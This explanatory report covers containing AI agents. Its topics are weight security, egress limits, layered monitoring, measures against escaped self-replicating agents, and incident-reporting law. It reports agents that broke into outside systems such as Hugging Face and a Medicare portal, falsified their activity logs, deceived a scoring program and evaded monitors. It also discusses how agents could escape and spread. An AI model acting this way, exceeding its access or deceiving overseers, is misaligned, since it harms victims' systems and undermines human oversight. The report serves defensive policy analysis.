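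RAND's levels concern people trying to steal weights. An agent working inside the company is already inside its outer defences, and METR found that such agents often have permissions comparable to an employee's, so the measures against insiders are the most relevant. Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights, allows only approved programs to run on staff computers, and controls how staff make changes to its systems. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, developers are also increasingly keeping weights only inside data centres, which leaves fewer copies to guard.

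Requiring approval for access to weights delays researchers, who need them to train, test and study a model. Each approval also takes a colleague's time. After July, OpenAI disrupted research much more by shutting down all work on the research model responsible for most of the intrusion and on models derived from it. It also moved the weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

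### How slow transfers buy time

Egress control, a limit on what data may leave a network and how fast, is the last barrier to self-exfiltration. It relies on the weights being large. A one-terabyte file would take about 11.6 days to leave at 1 megabyte per second, but less than 17 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second.

The delay gives defenders time to notice the transfer, cut the connection and replace any credentials involved. If they have a one in three chance of noticing an unusual transfer on each day it continues, they would catch the 11.6-day transfer about 99 per cent of the time, but the 17-minute one only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

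In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits on outgoing data preliminary. It expected eventually to lower them until even an attacker who had badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to take weights out before someone noticed. OpenAI's August plan includes checks for unusual volumes of outgoing data on the connections it still permits.

A low limit causes little trouble for emails and documents, which are small. It causes more when staff legitimately need to move something large, such as a new model to another data centre. The company must plan those transfers in advance, provide a separate route for them and have someone approve them.

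### Why the layers must be independent

OpenAI concluded from what happened in July that no single control should count as fully reliable. It now wants several overlapping controls for each security objective, covering prevention, detection and response. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, applies the same idea to a model's whole life: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release.

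The benefit of layered security depends on the layers failing for different reasons. Suppose three checks each catch half of all attempts. If they are independent, an attempt gets past all three with a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, so together they catch 87.5 per cent. If they share a weakness and all miss the same attempts, they catch only 50 per cent, the same as one check alone.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If each of the three checks catches half of all attempts, but all three miss the same 30 per cent and are independent on the rest, together they catch about 68 per cent. A fourth check with the same weakness could raise this to no more than 70 per cent, so the company would do better to replace one of the three with a check that works differently.

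AI monitors are likely to share weaknesses with the agents they watch. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) observe that monitors are now the main form of oversight for agents inside developers, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. Such a monitor may have had much the same training as the agent it watches. They propose that independent evaluators working inside the company should test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that they are trustworthy.

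The two July incidents are a good reason to keep ordinary security tools alongside AI monitors. In both, an alert from general security monitoring led staff to end the tests, and neither alert required anyone to understand an agent's reasoning. Both alerts came late, so the incidents don't show that such tools are enough.

Layers of defence can also weaken over time. OpenAI points out that its systems change constantly, and that a mistake, or several unrelated changes over a few days, can open an unintended gap. It therefore plans to test its defences continuously with its own AI models. This takes computing power and staff time for as long as the systems keep changing.

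### Whether the changes worked

Neither OpenAI nor AISI has published a direct comparison of how agents behaved before and after the changes. OpenAI's closest equivalent is a set of retrospective tests, including a preliminary one of "auto-review", a system it already offered to customers. In auto-review, a second model checks any command that needs special permission before it runs. OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. But the agents in those sessions had never had a command blocked, and they might have behaved differently if they had.

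In October, OpenAI reported that it had also tested its new containment by having its strongest models attack it, and that they had found weaknesses. These show that the containment was inadequate as first built, even though OpenAI had designed it with the July intrusion in mind. OpenAI then moved to resume frontier training with stronger defences.

In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would join its staff in testing its defences. The outside researchers bring different experience, but they will use OpenAI's models, so they may miss some of the same problems as the staff. Tests of a finished model can't replace tests of these defences. Apollo Research argues that testing the version about to be released could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases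 for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It described a full safety case, a complete argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as a goal.

On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three promised changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations. Finishing this first phase of the work does not show that it succeeded. Less than two weeks later, AISI warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices used to oversee the most advanced systems.

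AISI could test its changes with fairly few runs. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs in July. If the changes had no effect, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no such action in 13 new runs of the same test. That figure is uncertain because the July runs were not fully independent, as some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left. Detecting a change in the rate of a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs would take far more runs, and a few months without such an action would be little evidence of a change.

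## Stopping an agent that has left its developer

If a developer's defences fail, or if someone builds an agent on an open-weight model that nobody can recall, others have to stop the agent. The companies that rent it computers, hold its money and carry its traffic each control something it needs, and the police can reach hardware within their borders. None of them has yet had to deal with a full escape, so the best evidence of how they would manage comes from their everyday work against criminals, some planning papers from 2025, and OpenAI's slow disclosure of a breach in Australia.

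### What outsiders can cut off

A hosting company can close an account and stop everything running under it. To find the account, it needs the machine's network address and the time of the activity. If the agent rented the machine itself, closing the account harms few other people, but if it broke into a machine rented by a dental practice, the practice loses its bookings too. The company also needs records it can trust. In July, OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their activity records, and in October METR argued that the tools for observing agents should count as security-critical infrastructure. A host's own logs, stored where customers can't edit them, are therefore better evidence than files on the suspect machine.

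A bank or payment company can freeze an account if it can link the account to the agent and has legal grounds, such as suspected fraud. This works only on money that a company holds for the agent. If a bank freezes the wrong account, the account holder may be unable to pay rent or wages until the bank corrects the error.

Network operators can isolate a machine remotely if they have its current address. Many customers can share one address, so a hasty block might disconnect a whole office. If the agent's model runs on the isolated machine, the agent is contained but can keep running until someone reaches the hardware to shut it down.

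Seizing the hardware stops the copy of the agent running on it and preserves the evidence. Police need to know where the machine is, and they usually need a warrant, or help from another country's police if it is abroad. A server in a data centre may hold other customers' work, and seizing it would cut off their access.

All four measures depend on someone tracing harmful activity to a particular machine, account or owner. Hugging Face locked the intruders out of its systems in July without knowing whose agents they were. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Those agents belonged to a well-known company that could stop them all. An agent without an operator would probably be harder to trace, and nobody could stop it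 with one decision.

Governments would face the same problem on a larger scale. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it only in the second turn, set about a week later. Identifying the attacker was a key need because it would shape the international response. A government that blamed a rival state for an agent's attack could start a second crisis.

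### Identity checks for buyers of computing power

Identity checks would give investigators a name to start from, and might stop some agents from renting computers. Banks already have to know who their customers are. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar scheme for companies that sell the very large amounts of computing power needed to train leading models. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

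Both proposals were mainly about people, the first about developers of dangerous models and the second about foreign hackers. Running an agent takes far less computing power than training its model, so a scheme meant to catch agents would have to cover much smaller purchases. Students, small businesses and hobbyists would then have to hand over documents, which the provider would have to store safely. Some honest customers would have no acceptable documents.

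How well such checks would work against an agent is uncertain. AISI's RepliBench tests used only a simplified version, and a willing human backer could supply genuine documents. In that case, the check would still leave a record of a real person whom the police could question.

### Whether a shutdown would be practicable

Outsiders could plausibly shut down an escaped agent. It has to run on specialised processors, use electricity and generate network traffic, and the processors' owner will probably want them back. Hosting companies and police already remove malicious programs that are much smaller than an AI model and so easier to hide. The agent would also need time to copy itself. In Palisade's experiment, each hop to a new computer took nearly an hour, even with easy targets. If the first few copies are in known places, the measures described above should be enough to stop the agent.

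The argument against being able to stop such an agent is that every copy would have to be removed. Police did not manage this with the Emotet malware, which returned after an international operation against it. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024), by Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, found no decisive barrier to agents multiplying on a large scale. An agent can also move to another country faster than a request for legal help can get there.

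Suppose a population of agents doubles every day, and defenders then remove 60 per cent of the copies. The population shrinks by a fifth each day, and a thousand copies fall to one in about a month. If defenders remove only 40 per cent, the population grows by a fifth each day and exceeds a quarter of a million after the same month, provided that the copies can find enough hardware to run on. If the population instead takes three days to double, removing just over a fifth of the copies each day is enough to shrink it. These calculations assume that all copies are equally easy to find, but the last ones would probably be the hardest.

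Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, considers a scenario in which all this has already failed. An AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens human well-being on a large scale and the survival of the US government. Vermeer examines three measures the United States might take alone and at short notice.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Affecting the whole world would probably take hundreds of detonations. Buildings would shield many computers, and the pulse could wreck the power supplies that people needed to fight back. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them.

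Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but disrupt finance, public safety and industry. The internet has no central switch, and much of its infrastructure lies outside the United States. A shutdown would at best stop the AI from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to remove it from every machine and organise that work without the internet.

The third measure is to release specialised AI programs that either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. Defenders could give their programs whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to use whatever computing power it could find. However, the programs might lose if they are strictly limited, and loosening those limits enough for them to win might let them escape control too.

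Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so prevention matters most. This conclusion concerns a worldwide catastrophe, not every escaped agent. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but says they would probably be better wherever authorities can identify specific targets. The optimists and pessimists are therefore mostly describing different moments after an escape. A shutdown looks practicable while there are few copies and someone knows where they are, but becomes much less practicable with each day that nobody notices the escape.

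### Planning before an emergency

Vermeer also concludes that governments should agree on their plans in advance, since fast local action by many partners looks more promising than one drastic act. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, another RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that little of this planning had been done. Governments and companies had not agreed on which warning signs mattered, and there was no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Containment might fail if an AI system gained significant control over resources before anyone detected the danger.

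They recommend that developers set out who must alert whom, rehearse the procedure regularly, and prepare containment measures they can use quickly. Governments should consider mandatory reporting of incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and keep track of computing resources. None of this requires new technology, but rehearsals take staff away from other work, and tracking computing power would mean collecting information about many customers who have done nothing wrong.

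A government also needs the authority to act on a warning. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise as AI accelerates research, including risks from agents used only inside the company. Governments might then need new legal powers to intervene quickly. The recommendations came from a workshop with 20 participants and are not binding. The paper warned in April 2025 that most of the necessary safety practices would take more than two years to prepare.

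Another way to prepare is to protect likely targets. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that if society could stop a hostile AI when it tried to do harm, it would matter less whether the AI came from a careless company, a criminal or a public download. Measures that work only inside a developer lack this advantage. But hardening would require securing a great many systems, including obscure ones such as a portal for medical statistics.

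### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September.

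The harm was small. Richard Marles, acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, said that the files contained aggregated medical statistics and no individual's medical data, and that the agent had not compromised the system itself. The delay in disclosure caused more anger, and Kobie (2026) reports Albanese's complaint about it in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

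At least two months passed between the breach and the notice, and perhaps more than three. Services Australia could have learned from a prompt notice when the agent got in, what it opened, which login details it used and whether it still had access. The agency could then have checked its own records and looked for the same activity elsewhere. Each week of delay makes it more likely that someone has deleted the records or that another agent has reused the access.

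A deadline would help only if the developer noticed that its agent had left the permitted area, worked out whose system it had entered and found the right person to tell. Reporting periods usually start when the company discovers a breach, so a company with poor monitoring could take three months to discover one and still report on time. If the period started with the breach, companies would have a reason to monitor better, but they might also break the law by failing to report breaches they had no reasonable way of knowing about. One compromise is to start the period when a reasonably careful company would have known.

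If OpenAI had known about the breach at once and reported it within 15 days, the report would have arrived before OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, provided the breach happened in the first three weeks of June. An outside body might then have asked, before agents reached Hugging Face, how they were reaching other organisations' systems. It is unclear whether this would have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI had warnings of its own and restarted the tests anyway.

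Existing Australian law fits the case poorly. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an analysis by the law firm Sparke Helmore, describes incidents like this as a new and evolving category of cyber risk. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, which is hard to prove when an agent acted alone. The national data-breach scheme puts the duty to notify on the organisation that held the personal information, not on the intruder, and the files in this case contained no personal information. A government taskforce is examining whether OpenAI broke the law and whether the law needs to change.

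### Independent investigation

A promptly notified victim learns what happened but not why. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, METR published a proposal for investigating why such incidents happen. According to The Decoder, the proposal would have companies keep systematic records of incidents in which agents violate their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

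Investigators would first establish the extent of the misbehaviour: which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether the agents tried to deceive people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned remedy would address the cause or only the latest symptom.

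To answer these questions, outsiders would need to run the models themselves in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. In the most thorough investigations, they might have the company retrain a model without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts sooner from a narrower one.

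The investigation at OpenAI in August met only part of this standard. Training was outside their remit, so Wijk and colleagues could describe the agents' behaviour much better than they could explain its origin. They published findings that corrected OpenAI's own explanation, so a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* went too far in objecting that nobody should call it independent. But the commenter was right that OpenAI controlled the access, and could have withdrawn its cooperation or declined to invite the investigators next time. United States law lets air-accident investigators demand evidence, so they don't depend on an airline's invitation.

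Aviation also has a good way of learning from cases like the Medicare breach, in which little went wrong. Since the 1970s, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots, and those who report promptly get some protection from penalties. A similar system for AI companies would encourage disclosure, though it would be hard to defend if it also protected them from claims by people their agents had harmed.

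### What the law requires

Two laws already require some developers to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models sold in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority.

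| Arrangement | Who has undertaken to report | Deadline | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models | Without undue delay | Binding, with fines |
| EU code of practice | Developers that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act |
| California's law | Developers of models above a threshold of training computation | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Binding, with civil penalties |
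| Paris Call | Countries and companies that signed it | None | A promise |

The definitions matter more than the deadlines because they determine which incidents a law covers. California's law covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen weights or loss of control. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts too, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. On the facts made public so far, the Medicare breach fits none of these categories. The Hugging Face intrusion might fit the last one, although the agents were mainly trying to deceive a scoring program.

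The EU's code of practice comes closer. Under it, developers should send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including cases where a model copies out its own weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. But a few files of Australian statistics probably would not count as a serious breach, and European rules probably would not cover an incident with no victim in Europe. A report would also have gone to officials in Brussels, and the code does not require a developer to tell the organisation that its agent entered. Governments could close this gap fairly easily by adding a duty to notify the victim.

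Ordinary computer-access laws also apply, whatever a country decides about AI. Liu reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the Hugging Face intrusion. The group is not seeking damages, but wants a court order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the case has no merit. At a Senate hearing the next day, Senator Josh Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent breaches, but without a duty to report them, it might also give companies a reason not to disclose breaches that nobody had traced to them.

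### The European inquiries and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, after the July intrusion, the AI Office has been able to investigate developers and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties it enforces had already applied for a year. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Its first move was to send formal requests for information on matters such as security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

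*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could follow in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It wanted to know whether the breaches affected any organisation in the EU.

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents were taking part in tests. Most of OpenAI's agents also ran on a model that the company never meant to release. On this reading, the Act would cover an agent that broke into a hospital only if its model was already on the market.

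The opposing argument is that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. The Act's wording gives this some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to address risks that may stem from development as well as from sale or use. Some of OpenAI's agents also ran on a public model, for which the case for exemption looks weaker. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to reach Hugging Face.

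The exemption makes sense for an experiment that can affect only the laboratory running it, but it is much harder to justify once the experiment reaches strangers' computers. But a court would have to interpret the Act as written, and the lawyers who doubt the Commission's authority here have a serious case. If they win, the EU would need to amend the Act to cover the stage at which the most serious known breakouts have happened.

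### Promises between governments

International arrangements are weaker. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they set no deadlines. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

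After a summit in September, the US government announced a separate channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help with the problem that RAND's players faced, because one government could tell the other that an attack came from an agent nobody controlled. The other government would still have to believe the warning, and neither government can pass on a warning that its own companies have not given it.
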